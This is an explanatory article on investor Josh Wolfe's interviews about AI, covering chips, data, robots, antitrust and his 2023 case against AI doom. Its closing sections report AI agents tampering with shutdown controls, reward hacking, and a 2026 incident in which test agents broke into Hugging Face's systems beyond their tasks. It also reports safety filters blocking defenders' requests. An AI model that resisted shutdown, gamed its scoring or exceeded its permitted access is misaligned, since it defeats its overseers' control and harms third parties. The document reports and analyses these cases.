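# Josh Wolfe's podcast and television interviews on AI

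## Who Wolfe is and what he said before ChatGPT

Josh Wolfe is an American investor and the co-founder and managing partner of Lux Capital, a venture capital firm in New York. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies. Most of these companies disappoint, but the firms hope a few will return many times the money invested. Lux invests in science and engineering, including satellites, drug discovery, robots, defence, nuclear waste and artificial intelligence. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Wolfe has talked about AI at length on podcasts. He has forecast who will profit from it, argued against people who fear it will end in catastrophe and, more recently, warned that the boom is heading for a crash. He often has money in the companies he discusses.

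### Career and holdings

Wolfe grew up in Coney Island, Brooklyn, where his mother taught special education in the public schools. He described this upbringing in SALT's *Investing in Innovation & Deeptech with Josh Wolfe*, an interview at an investment conference, and traced his competitiveness to resentment of people who had inherited their wealth. According to 25iq's *Lessons from Josh Wolfe (Lux Capital)* (2018), he earned a degree in economics and finance at Cornell and then worked at the banks Salomon Smith Barney and Merrill Lynch.

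Wolfe and Peter Hébert started Lux in their early twenties, around the time the dot-com boom turned to bust. In Compound's *A Conversation with Josh Wolfe*, an interview from about 2022, he recalled that two subjects on the edge of science fiction interested him most in those years, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Lux wrote a market report on nanotechnology and sold a few hundred copies at $4,750 each, which kept the firm in business and got Wolfe into the offices of famous investors. He warned in the same interview that people are unreliable narrators of their own past. That warning could fairly apply to his memory of an early interest in AI, since the report Lux sold was about nanotechnology.

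Bill Conway, a co-founder of the private equity firm Carlyle, backed the first fund. Lux then set out to raise $100 million from a wider group and stopped at $92.1 million. In August 2018, Capital Allocators (2018), a podcast about professional investors, introduced Lux as a $1.5 billion firm. The figure was $4 billion by about 2022 and $5 billion by December 2025.

Of Wolfe's investments, hosts most like to retell the story of Kurion, a company he helped found in 2008 to clean up nuclear waste. While other investors were crowding into solar power and biofuels, Lux studied each stage of the nuclear industry, from uranium mining to reactors, and chose waste because nobody had solved that problem. Three years later the Fukushima reactors failed in Japan, and Kurion was among the first companies called in. Wolfe says that Lux "got very lucky when Japan got very unlucky". The French utility group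 Veolia bought Kurion in February 2016 for nearly $400 million, 34 times what Lux had put in, according to Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Investing at the Cutting Edge* (2024).

Four holdings matter most for what he says about AI:

- Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share AI models. Lux led its $100 million funding round in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.
- Runway makes models that generate video.
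- Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024, builds models that control robots.
- Anduril makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. Lux backed it "before defense tech was a category", in the words of Fortune's *How this multi-millionaire investor spots billion-dollar ideas* (2026).

Older investments used AI as a tool. Planet photographs the Earth from small satellites, and its customers use software to analyse the images. Recursion uses computer vision to see how cells respond to drugs. Wolfe also takes positions on large listed companies. A German stock-market podcast reported in September 2025 that he was betting against Nvidia and Oracle and in favour of SK Hynix, the Korean memory-chip maker, according to the episode notes in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of josh wolfe*. The claim is second-hand, but it is relevant when weighing his opinions on chips.

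### The directional arrow of progress

Wolfe's best-known idea is what he calls the directional arrow of progress, a long technological trend whose direction an investor can foresee without yet knowing which company will win or who will found it. The idea reached a wide audience through Patrick O'Shaughnessy's podcast Invest Like the Best. Wolfe first appeared there in February 2018, in an episode O'Shaughnessy titled *This is Who You Are Up Against*, and returned a year later for *The Tech Imperative*, whose introduction lists "arrows of human progress" as a topic. When O'Shaughnessy was later interviewed on the business podcast Acquired, he still counted the idea among the best any guest had given him. He explained that many technology trends can be plotted as a line, which an investor can then extend. As his own example, he said that commissions on share trades fell for decades, and the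 brokerage Robinhood jumped straight to the end point by charging nothing.

Wolfe put this idea most plainly in the SALT interview. He said lighting had gone from flames to incandescent bulbs to LEDs, storage from spinning disks to solid-state chips, and transport from horses to cars to electric cars, and that transport was now moving toward self-driving electric cars. He said none of these changes would reverse.

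*Why This VC Is Pouring Millions Into Startups Building 'a Sci-Fi Future'* (Marinova, 2018) gives a fuller example of how Wolfe gets from a trend to an investment. He described what Lux called the half-life of technology intimacy, the idea that computers keep moving closer to the body. He dated the mainframe to 50 years before the interview, the personal computer to 25, the laptop to 12, the iPhone to six and a half, Apple's watch to three and its wireless earphones to one. He concluded that control by voice and gesture would come next. Lux had accordingly invested in CTRL-labs, which read the nerve signals going to the hand so that a wearer could operate a machine with a small movement, or just by intending to make one.

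Each interval in that list is roughly half the one before, which is presumably where "half-life" comes from. The real dates do not fit that pattern. Apple put the iPhone on sale in 2007, eleven years before the interview, and IBM launched its PC in 1981, 37 years before. The order is still right, from the computer room to the desk to the pocket to the wrist, but it can't be used to predict when the next move will come. A venture fund badly needs to know that, because it must return its investors' money in ten years or so.

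The line also doesn't point specifically to CTRL-labs. If computers keep getting closer to the body, they naturally end up inside it, as in Elon Musk's plan for brain implants, which Marinova had just raised with Wolfe. Wolfe dismissed implants because, he said, the best neuroscientists laughed at the idea. That may have been a good reason to prefer the wristband in 2018, but it is a judgement about surgery and engineering that can't be derived by extrapolation. Extrapolation has much the same limit with the spinning disks, which have vanished from laptops but still hold most of the data in data centres because they cost less per byte.

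So the arrow offers less guidance than its name suggests. It narrows the search, but the rest takes ordinary technical judgement. Wolfe came close to conceding this at SALT when he was asked where biology would be in 20 years. He said he had no idea, and that his job was to find the people inventing it.

He pairs the arrow with a rule about price, which matters more for AI. He told SALT that the best investment is something inevitable that the rest of the market believes is impossible, because the doubt keeps it cheap. He told Compound that the best predictor of a sector's future returns is how much capital is flowing into it. Returns can be high for an investor who is right about a sector where capital is scarce, but they will be poor once everybody has invested. An investor who believes in both the arrow and the rule can think a technology is certain to succeed and still think most of the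 money going into it will be lost. Before 2022, these beliefs led Wolfe towards neglected fields. Once AI became the most crowded trade in the world, the same reasoning gave him grounds for alarm about a technology he still believed in.

### Where AI stood in his thinking by 2022

Wolfe's last major interview before ChatGPT was probably his second on Capital Allocators, hosted by Ted Seides. The episode, *Caution and Innovation at Lux Capital*, is undated but probably from 2022, because it describes Lux as a $4 billion firm, the figure Wolfe gave Compound after Lux had sent out its letter for the first quarter of that year. According to the programme's summary, the interview covers his cautious view of the venture market and then eight arrows: Africa, space, crypto, smell, the tools of science, the systems a metaverse would run on, "elemental power", and deception and how to detect it.

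AI is missing from the list, but the list is only a few lines of programme notes for an hour of talk, so the omission may not mean much. Lux was investing in AI at the time, and led the Hugging Face round that same year. Some of the listed themes also depend on AI, since software that recognises a smell or spots a faked video uses machine learning.

The SALT interview is a better guide because a full transcript exists. It is also undated, but Wolfe mentions Visa's purchase of a digital collectible, which happened in August 2021. Asked where Lux would invest a new $1.5 billion, he named three areas: the ways people control computers, the resolution of scientific imaging, and space. He still brought up AI repeatedly, nearly always as a tool for other work. In his examples, it searched Planet's satellite images for signs of a Chinese ghost town or a delayed ship, and processed genetic sequences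 much as language software processes text. He argued that biotech and software investors had kept to their own fields, and that combining the two would be "absolutely explosive". He thought the most underrated area was the tools scientists use, and acknowledged that Lux had built a portfolio there.

This was a reasonable position in 2021, and AI has since become a serious scientific tool. But Wolfe did not predict in the interview a general-purpose system that the public could talk to, or how much companies would spend on building one. He came closest in his remark about genetic sequences and language software, but he mentioned language only as a comparison, and the business he was describing was in biology.

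At SALT, Wolfe also discussed AI as a field of rivalry with China. He called China a formidable foe, particularly in AI and biotech, because mass surveillance lets it gather data that civil liberties often put out of reach in the United States. He also said that China and Russia had tied their civilian technology to their armed forces through "military civil fusion", a term that properly refers to a Chinese policy of making civilian technology and research serve the military. He argued that American engineers should work with the Pentagon again, as they had in the early Cold War, when defence contracts helped to build Silicon Valley. Around 2018, Tony Thomas, then the four-star general running US Special Operations Command, sent Wolfe to Asia to ask soldiers which of their equipment was bad. Wolfe learned, for example, that troops under thick jungle canopy in the Philippines could not track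 one another's positions as a family can with iPhones. Thomas later retired and joined Lux, and the two men discussed autonomous weapons, semiconductors and the ethics of investing in defence in *Josh Wolfe and Tony Thomas* (2021), an episode of Invest Like the Best.

Wolfe told Compound that the mood resembled the third quarter of 2000, when the worst of the dot-com crash was still to come. He expected a dark recession and years of flat markets. The recession did not happen, ChatGPT was released within months, and American share prices were setting records again by early 2024. He was more accurate about the venture market, which had taken in far too much money in 2021, than about the economy as a whole.

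### The interviews since ChatGPT

From 2023, hosts wanted to hear about AI itself, and the conversations began to include technical terms. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Training builds the model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer a request. An open model, which Wolfe usually calls "open source", is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produced. A closed model is available only through its owner's service and on its owner's terms.

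Existential risk from AI, casually called "doom", is the possibility that AI kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. People who take it seriously often appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly disastrous technology should be held back until someone has shown it is safe. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was a movement prominent online in 2023 that wanted technology developed as fast as possible. Wolfe and Lux placed themselves between the two camps and called their position techno-pragmatism, which meant going ahead with the technology and letting criticism and competition correct the errors.

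Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots interviewed Wolfe in 2023 for *An Early Investor in AI Explains How They're Thinking About the Space*, which opened with the "AI mania" and covered who would actually win. He returned to the show in 2024 and 2025. In November 2023 he argued against AI doom on Lux's own podcast. His busiest year was 2025, which began with The Knowledge Project's *Josh Wolfe*, a two-hour interview on the limits of AI and what remains for people to do. Geopolitics and research then took up more of the conversation in Newcomer's *Josh Wolfe on America's Next War and Why It Isn't Taiwan*, ChinaTalk's *Josh Wolfe on Elon and the Tech Right, R&D, and Parenting*, and Capital Allocators' *Josh Wolfe & Brett McGurk*, where he appeared with McGurk, a former US official who had become a partner at Lux.

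| Programme | Host | Date | Subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd Lots (Bloomberg) | Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway | 2023, 2024, 2025 | The business of AI | Yes |
| Lux Capital's podcast | In-house | November 2023 | AI doom and regulation | Yes |
| The Knowledge Project | Shane Parrish | 4 March 2025 | Limits of AI, science, work | Yes |
| Newcomer | Eric Newcomer | 2 May 2025 | China and defence | Not confirmed |
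| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider | 2025 | American research, the tech right | Yes |
| At Barron's | Barron's | 4 September 2025 | Venture capital, science, China | Not confirmed |
| Capital Allocators | Ted Seides | 8 December 2025 | Venture capital and geopolitics | Not confirmed |
| Fortune's Term Sheet | Allie Garfinkle | 24 June 2026 | AI crash, defence, the venture shakeout | Video; transcript not confirmed |

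The table includes no CNBC or Bloomberg Television segments because no text of them was available, so Wolfe may have discussed AI on either channel. His three appearances on Invest Like the Best with known dates were all between 2018 and 2021.

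## The 2023 and 2024 Odd Lots interviews on who profits from AI

When Wolfe first went on Odd Lots, in July 2023, AI was the one part of venture capital where money was still easy to raise. In *An Early Investor in AI Explains How They’re Thinking About the Space*, he said the profits from AI would go mostly to already large companies, and to a few small ones with something others could not easily get. He expected 99% of the start-ups in such a boom to fail.

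He was especially dismissive of companies that put a friendly interface on somebody else's model. His example was an app that charged $20 for a hundred cartoonish portraits of the customer. Wolfe considered this a feature rather than a company, because Adobe or Microsoft could add it to their own software. When he returned in April 2024, for Odd Lots' *Lux Capital’s Josh Wolfe on Investing in Robotics*, he said a batch of such companies had raised money and faded away. He also admitted that Lux had probably made a mistake when it met the founder of Perplexity, a search service that answers long questions and cites its sources, and decided not to invest. Perplexity had started out largely on other firms' models, so it was close to the kind of company he had dismissed. In August 2026 the headline of Parekh (2026), in *‘The World on its Shoulders’ in AI. Nvidia’s Mega Week. ARD #147*, put a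 Perplexity deal at more than $30 billion.

### Scarce data and specialised models

Wolfe looks for whatever is scarce, and in 2023 he thought that was shifting from models and chips to data. A few years earlier, few people knew how to build a large model and few could afford the chips. By 2023, researchers were publishing models on Hugging Face for anyone to use. Cryptocurrency miners were selling their graphics chips to AI researchers for cents on the dollar, and Together Compute, a Lux company, was training models on idle machines. Once rivals can all get similar models and chips, a company needs data the others lack. As examples, he named the data held by banks and hospitals, Amazon's records of what people buy and Spotify's records of what they listen to.

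He then predicted that the next wave would be small models for finance and health care. GPT-4 was trained on the public internet, including Reddit and Twitter, and he blamed the misinformation there for its made-up answers. Banks and hospitals can't tolerate such answers, so they would want smaller models trained on reliable records. His favourite was Bloomberg, which had recently built a financial model called BloombergGPT. The hosts, who work for Bloomberg, said they had not told him to say this.

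Wolfe was right that algorithms would become abundant. By his own count in April 2024, Hugging Face held nearly 60,000 models for generating text. But computing power has not become abundant. Fortune (2026) described a shortage of memory chips so severe that the price of entry-level 5G phones in India had risen about 30% since October and Sony had added up to $150 to the price of the PlayStation 5. StationLM, a service that summarises podcasts, cites an SK Hynix executive who put demand for the memory used in AI chips at five or six times supply. Wolfe may only have been early, since memory prices have always crashed when new factories opened, and the next ones should reach full production in late 2027 or 2028. But he soon bet on scarcity himself. Konduparty, a journalist who wrote about him in 2026, credits him with a successful call on SK Hynix in 2024.

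His forecast about small models, as he stated it, has done badly. Later in 2023, GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on several public tests of financial language. Part of the trouble is his diagnosis. A model trained only on true sentences will still guess when it lacks the answer, so cleaner data alone can't solve the problem. A company can also use its private records without training a model on them, by putting them in the context window, the text a model can take in with a single request.

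Wolfe was excited by context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. He said OpenAI's held about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Anthropic's 100,000. He expected longer ones to transform biology, where a genome runs to millions of tokens. He did not connect this to finance, where a bank has much less reason to build its own model if a general one can read its files on request.

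The bank's files keep their value either way, and Wolfe has kept that part of the argument. Farnam Street, which produces The Knowledge Project, lists the idea that good data beats better models among the themes of his 2025 interview. Whether the owners of data will profit is less clear. On Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, the analyst Doug O'Laughlin suggested that AI agents may disrupt Bloomberg, whose main product is a terminal that people read. Even with excellent data, Bloomberg could lose customers who no longer need the terminal.

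### Nvidia and CUDA

Wolfe took an early interest in Nvidia, and Konduparty dates his call on the company to 2016. Lux had put about $25 million into Zoox, a self-driving car company, and on a visit Wolfe was annoyed to find rooms of engineers who seemed to be playing video games. They were running thousands of simulated drives a second to train the cars. Two of the people there were from Nvidia and had chips the company had not yet released.

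By July 2023 Nvidia was worth $1 trillion and Wolfe had become wary of it, partly because he thought everyone agreed it had won and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was coming to be seen as a prophet. He compared this to the old joke that an athlete's form collapses after he appears on the cover of Sports Illustrated. He also had a technical reason, which concerned CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips.

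CUDA is Nvidia's software for writing routines that divide a calculation among the thousands of small processors on each of its graphics chips. These routines run only on Nvidia's chips, so a company with years of CUDA code would need an expensive rewrite to switch. PyTorch, which came out of Meta, lets researchers describe a model in Python, then calls routines suited to the chip they are using. Triton, from OpenAI, is a simpler language for writing the routines themselves, and it also works on some other makers' chips. Wolfe argued that developers who moved to these tools would stop caring whose chip they used, and that Nvidia's rival AMD could then come from behind.

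Wolfe talked about CUDA, PyTorch and Triton as competing languages, but on an Nvidia chip PyTorch itself relies on CUDA. A researcher who writes only PyTorch can in principle switch to AMD, but AMD still has to supply routines as fast and reliable as Nvidia's, and Nvidia started many years earlier.

As a forecast about Nvidia, this was wrong. Parekh put the company's value at $5 trillion in August 2026, after 14 straight quarters of results above analysts' estimates. Benzinga's *Dan Loeb Touted Semiconductors As The 'Most Attractive Sector' In AI Boom* (2026) gives Nvidia's revenue for one quarter as $81.6 billion, up 85% in a year.

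He did better on CUDA. In Odd Lots' *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip*, Feldman says two of the three leading frontier models now use no CUDA. Feldman competes with Nvidia, so his claim should be treated with some caution, but Google does train its Gemini models on chips it designed. Nvidia has thrived anyway, perhaps because CUDA was never its real protection, as the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He thinks the largest gains come from designing the model, the software routines and the chip together. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, designed parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Google's chips struggle to run it. The market has also grown so fast that Nvidia could lose some work to rivals and still sell far more than before.

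Wolfe expressed doubts about Nvidia again in September 2025. The programme notes for Odd Lots' *Josh Wolfe on AI and the Breaking of Silicon Valley's Social Contract* list "why he thinks Nvidia may have run its course" among the topics. Nvidia was then worth somewhat more than $4 trillion, so this call has also been wrong so far, though following it would have cost investors much less. Other investors have had similar doubts. Benzinga reports that Dan Loeb's hedge fund sold nearly 90% of its Nvidia stake in early 2026. A crash could still prove them all right, but anyone who sold in July 2023 missed a fivefold rise.

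For 2023, Wolfe suggested Cloudflare, whose servers in cities around the world can run AI models close to their users. Its shares roughly tripled over the next two years, but Nvidia's rose more.

### Investments that come back as revenue

In the July 2023 interview, Wolfe also explained why cloud companies were keen to invest in AI labs. He said Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic. Anthropic needed computing power, so it spent the money on Google's cloud service, and Google recorded the payments as revenue. If all the money comes back this way, Google's only net expense is running the machines. In return, it gets a stake in the lab and $300 million of extra sales, which appear as growth in the cloud division's accounts even though Google supplied the money.

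Wolfe accurately described an arrangement that later became much bigger. *28 September 2025* (Evans, 2025) describes Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with the cash going towards Nvidia chips. Evans likened this to vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its customers' purchases, a popular practice in the telecoms bubble. By August 2026, according to Parekh, Nvidia had a $500 billion financing framework with six Wall Street firms and was guaranteeing up to a quarter of some deals. A guarantee is riskier than the arrangement Wolfe described, because Nvidia may have to find new money if a borrower fails, whereas Google could lose only what it had put in.

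Wolfe exaggerated when he called OpenAI "captive to Microsoft". Two years later OpenAI had signed a five-year, $300 billion computing deal with Oracle.

### The case against strict merger policy

Wolfe thought antitrust policy explained some of these arrangements. He said Microsoft knew that regulators would never let it buy OpenAI, so it invested on terms that gave it influence. He wanted regulators to allow more outright acquisitions. Large companies are the usual buyers of successful start-ups. If regulators block the sales, investors can't get their money out, and investors who expect this won't fund the next start-up. That would slow American AI, which he said the Chinese Communist Party would love. He blamed anger at social media since the 2016 election for turning Congress against the wrong target. He hoped for a change within a year or two, but admitted that this was "wishful thinking".

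Lux makes money when large companies buy its start-ups. Intel paid about $350 million for the chip company Nervana within a year of Lux's investment. Amazon bought Zoox for a little over $1 billion, and Johnson & Johnson bought Auris, which made surgical robots, for $6 billion by Wolfe's account. Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025) told investors that the firm had again sold its stakes in several companies and returned significant capital. Wolfe said he encourages such sales by having several corporate investors in a start-up, because each worries that a competitor will buy the company first. Google, Nvidia and Salesforce, for example, had all just invested in Runway.

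The usual reply is that a dominant company can buy a rival before the rival becomes a threat. Wolfe came close to making this point himself when he said that the Justice Department never topples a monopoly and that some small competitor always does, as Google did to Microsoft. His argument holds only if the competitor stays independent. Defenders of antitrust add that Google had room to grow partly because the government's case had made Microsoft cautious.

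Nvidia's $20 billion deal for Groq, which designed chips for inference, supports both sides. On a podcast that SaaStr wrote up, investors said Nvidia had neutralised a competitor for less than 1% of its own market value. But Groq's backers got three times the price at its last funding round, and they can put that money into other start-ups. Nvidia has also built Groq's design into its new Vera Rubin platform, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), so the technology may reach more customers than Groq could have found alone.

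Wolfe's argument also leaves out the stock market, where investors can sell their shares without a large company buying the business. Feldman took Cerebras public and says this created more than 800 millionaires. Going public suits few start-ups, but those that do it remain competitors to the large companies.

His best evidence came in April 2024, when he described how Microsoft had paid Inflection, a chatbot company, about $650 million to license its technology and had hired its leaders. Inflection's investors made a little money and Microsoft avoided a merger review. If regulators stop a purchase but not a deal like this one, the market loses the rival anyway. The link to China is the weakest part of his case, because it depends on progress being faster after a giant buys a start-up, and somebody could use it to defend almost any merger in a strategic industry.

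### Robots

By April 2024 Wolfe thought investors had crowded into chatbots, and he was looking at robots instead. He said Hugging Face had about 59,700 models for generating text and 19 for robots. That ratio of more than 3,000 to one exaggerates the gap. The text count includes many near-copies, because anyone can alter a model slightly and upload the result, and the robot count leaves out models that companies keep private.

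The shortage of training data was real, though. A text model can learn from Wikipedia, but nobody had recorded what it takes to fold a wet shirt. Data from factory robots is little help because they repeat a few movements in a controlled space, while a home robot has to cope with stairs, pets and furniture that gets moved. Wolfe cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can easily do many tasks that people find hard but have trouble with things a four-year-old does without thinking.

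Physical Intelligence, the Lux company he was there to talk about, was making the data itself. A person operates the robot remotely as it folds clothes or makes coffee, and the system records the movements and the force behind them. The operator repeats each task in different houses, with counters at different heights and with wet and dry clothes. Auris had worked in a similar way, with surgeons controlling the instruments by hand from a few feet away. Through transfer learning, what one robot learns can then carry over to others. People can also correct a robot by talking to it. Wolfe described one that was sorting nuts from M&M's and changed what it picked up when a researcher told it to. The company wanted one system to work on any make of robot.

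Wolfe predicted that a "ChatGPT-like moment" for robotics was coming soon. The prediction is too vague to score because he gave no date or test. When the host Joe Weisenthal asked whether he might have a laundry-folding robot within five years, Wolfe said he didn't know how to put odds on it and doubted that people would pay $5,000 or $10,000 for one. Physical Intelligence showed its software folding laundry in October 2024. The demonstration was impressive, but ChatGPT astonished people because they could try it themselves right away, and no robot has had a comparable audience.

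Wolfe did not believe in humanoid robots. He said a robot designed to open bottles should not copy a human hand, which has to twist seven times, just as a car designer would not copy Fred Flintstone's feet. He would use a suction cup and a drill, then swap them for another tool, like a Swiss army knife. He thought work on humanoids would end up being used in prosthetics or entertainment, and that home robots would look nothing like people.

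Supporters of humanoids reply that people have built stairs, door handles and tools for human bodies, so one human-shaped machine can use them all. Wolfe's own point about data supports their argument. The internet is full of videos of people using their hands, and a robot with hands can learn from those videos more directly than one with a suction cup.

Humanoid robots have since done some of the work Wolfe didn't expect them to do. Figure's robots loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, and Agility's Digit carries plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse. That counts against his forecast, though Digit's simple grippers are closer to his idea of a good robot hand than to a human hand. It is still unclear whether people will buy humanoids for their homes. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at $20,000, well above the price Wolfe thought people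 would refuse to pay.

### Electricity

Wolfe also told Odd Lots in April 2024 that the next bottleneck would be energy rather than chips. He said Nvidia's upcoming B100 chip would draw about 1,000 watts, 40% or 50% more than the H100. Amazon had just paid $650 million for a data centre in Pennsylvania with about a gigawatt of nuclear power, and he expected more deals like it.

He was right that power would become a serious constraint, but chips remained one too. In Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026), Patel compares the search for the bottleneck to whack-a-mole. In March 2026, he thought the bottleneck might be moving back to chip manufacturing. He did not think power was the ultimate limit, because data centres could find other ways to generate it.

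### Films, human company and jobs

Wolfe made his most precise forecast about Runway, another Lux company. Its chief executive expected that within two years people would generate a full feature film entirely by typing instructions for the actors, lighting and camera angles. Wolfe said it was going to happen. Weisenthal asked if he meant a full Hollywood feature, and Wolfe said "Exactly", then added that it would probably be shorter. By July 2025 small studios had released a few feature-length films that they billed as AI-made, such as the animated *Where the Robots Grow*. No Hollywood studio had released one, so the version Wolfe first agreed to was wrong, though the forecast was right if any feature-length film counts.

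He had what he called a contrarian view of where AI would lead. He predicted that machines would soon write most of the messages people receive and imitate voices as well. He had already trained a model on his child's voice and fooled his wife with it. He thought people would stop trusting what reached them through a screen and would pay for company they knew was human, perhaps in private clubs that ban devices. Convincing fakes have certainly spread, but he gave no measurable way to test the rest of the prediction. He also offered some evidence against the prediction in April 2024, when he said that some people were spending tens of thousands of dollars a month on AI girlfriends. If human company becomes scarce, some people will pay more for it, but others will settle for AI.

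Wolfe said AI threatened the jobs of office workers, who had assumed that automation would reach manual workers first. He expected technology to help nurses and plumbers, who were in short supply in the United States, rather than replace them. In 2023 he had said that AI would make average programmers almost indistinguishable from the best.

The order looks right so far, since AI can draft a contract but can't fix a boiler. The damage to office work is less clear. According to a labour-market discussion that StationLM summarised, freelancers were losing work to AI, while companies that adopted it were adding staff faster than those that had not. Growing companies may be quicker to buy new software, so this doesn't prove AI creates jobs.

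## The November 2023 argument against AI doom and AI regulation

On Odd Lots, Wolfe talked about who would make money from AI. In *Techno-Pragmatism*, an episode of Lux Capital's own podcast, he discussed whether AI might kill everyone. He mentioned that Elon Musk had spoken at the New York Times's DealBook conference "just yesterday", which dates the recording to 30 November 2023. OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within five days. Many people saw this as a fight between safety and speed, though the board said only that Altman had not been candid with it.

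The interviewer, Danny Crichton, works at Lux, and the occasion was Wolfe's latest quarterly letter to the firm's investors. The two agreed on nearly everything, although Crichton asked one hard question, about home-made Ebola. Even so, the interview seems to be Wolfe's fullest account of his views on existential risk.

Wolfe argued that people like to dominate one another but machines don't, because people set machines' goals. He said the real danger is a machine that refuses to do what its user asks, and the solution is to have plenty of other machines to ask, including open models. If someone uses AI to make a virus, he argued, someone else will use it to make the vaccine. He concluded that governments should leave AI alone and let companies regulate themselves.

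### Whether machines want power

Wolfe said he was "at the moment currently in the Yann LeCun camp". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared computing's highest prize for his work on neural networks. He was arguing publicly with people such as Max Tegmark, a physicist whose institute had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In Wolfe's retelling, LeCun argued that humans compete for status and money and enjoy bossing each other around, but machines have no such urge.

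Most people who worry about AI don't claim that it has one. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and resist interference. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the standard version, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom held that some aims are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying switched on is one such aim.

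The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a Facebook debate in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only reward is 1 for fetching coffee, and a probability *p* that a person will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person without penalty, its expected reward is 1. The robot therefore does better by disabling the person whenever *p* is greater than zero.

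LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, such as a penalty for harming people. In Russell's example, a penalty of *c* protects the person whenever *c* is larger than *p*. If the designer forgot something, he could add another term later, much as societies pass new laws. LeCun also thought that a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He pointed to orangutans, which are clever, live mostly alone and show no drive to dominate.

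Orangutans show that intelligence can exist without a drive for power, but that doesn't mean a company training a model to finish difficult tasks will end up with something like an orangutan. The penalty also works only if the designer foresees the harm or gets the chance to correct the omission, and a robot with a reason to avoid being switched off has much the same reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

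Thorstad offers a better defence of Wolfe's conclusion than the one Wolfe borrowed. He grants that power is useful for many goals, but says it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine with several goals might hold back in the same way, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for catastrophe don't rule this out.

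### Who decides what a machine wants

Wolfe's next premise was that "we program them to decide what incentives they're seeking". This is roughly true of ordinary software. With a modern AI model, developers choose what to reward during training and then have to find out what the model has learned. Thorstad describes a simulated gardener that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head, which kept it from seeing any dry ones. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

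Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as models improve, because a language model understands what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it answered no. But a model can give the right answer in a chat and still behave differently while carrying out a task.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on routine computing tasks, each with an official method and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cost-control system was about to end a training run, and the agent could either save its work and request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Across all tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing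 that the task was critical had no comparable effect.

These results give little evidence of a general urge for power. But they do show models breaking rules that kept them from finishing a task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply choose a machine's incentives.

In July 2026 something similar happened on a far larger scale to Hugging Face, a Lux company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR also found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

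In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

Wolfe was right about the motive, since METR describes agents trying to pass a test. But his argument requires that machines with no wish to dominate are safe, and these agents were not safe. They broke into another company because access helped them pursue a narrow goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. The attack was still much less serious than the catastrophe Thorstad discusses, and Hugging Face contained it.

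Wolfe appears not to have commented publicly on the break-in. About two weeks before it, Garfinkle (2026) wrote up Wolfe's latest known interview in *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe’s limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions*.

### Refusals and open models

Wolfe said a machine might want "denial, not domination". He had in mind ChatGPT declining a request, and he compared it to the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* telling Dave that it can't do what he asks. HAL is an odd choice because it has more in common with Russell's coffee robot than with a cautious chatbot. In the film, it refuses to let Dave back into the ship because it has learned that the crew plans to disconnect it, and by then it has killed the others.

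Wolfe thought denial was dangerous only if users had nowhere else to go. If ChatGPT refused someone, they could try Anthropic and then Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which would probably say yes "and tell me a dirty joke in the process". With enough competitors, denial became a "Kafkaesque nuisance". He wanted many rival systems, including the open models on Hugging Face and Meta's Llama.

Hugging Face had this problem after the break-in. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This is strong evidence for Wolfe's view that open models are a useful backup, though if anything he was too quick to call denial a nuisance.

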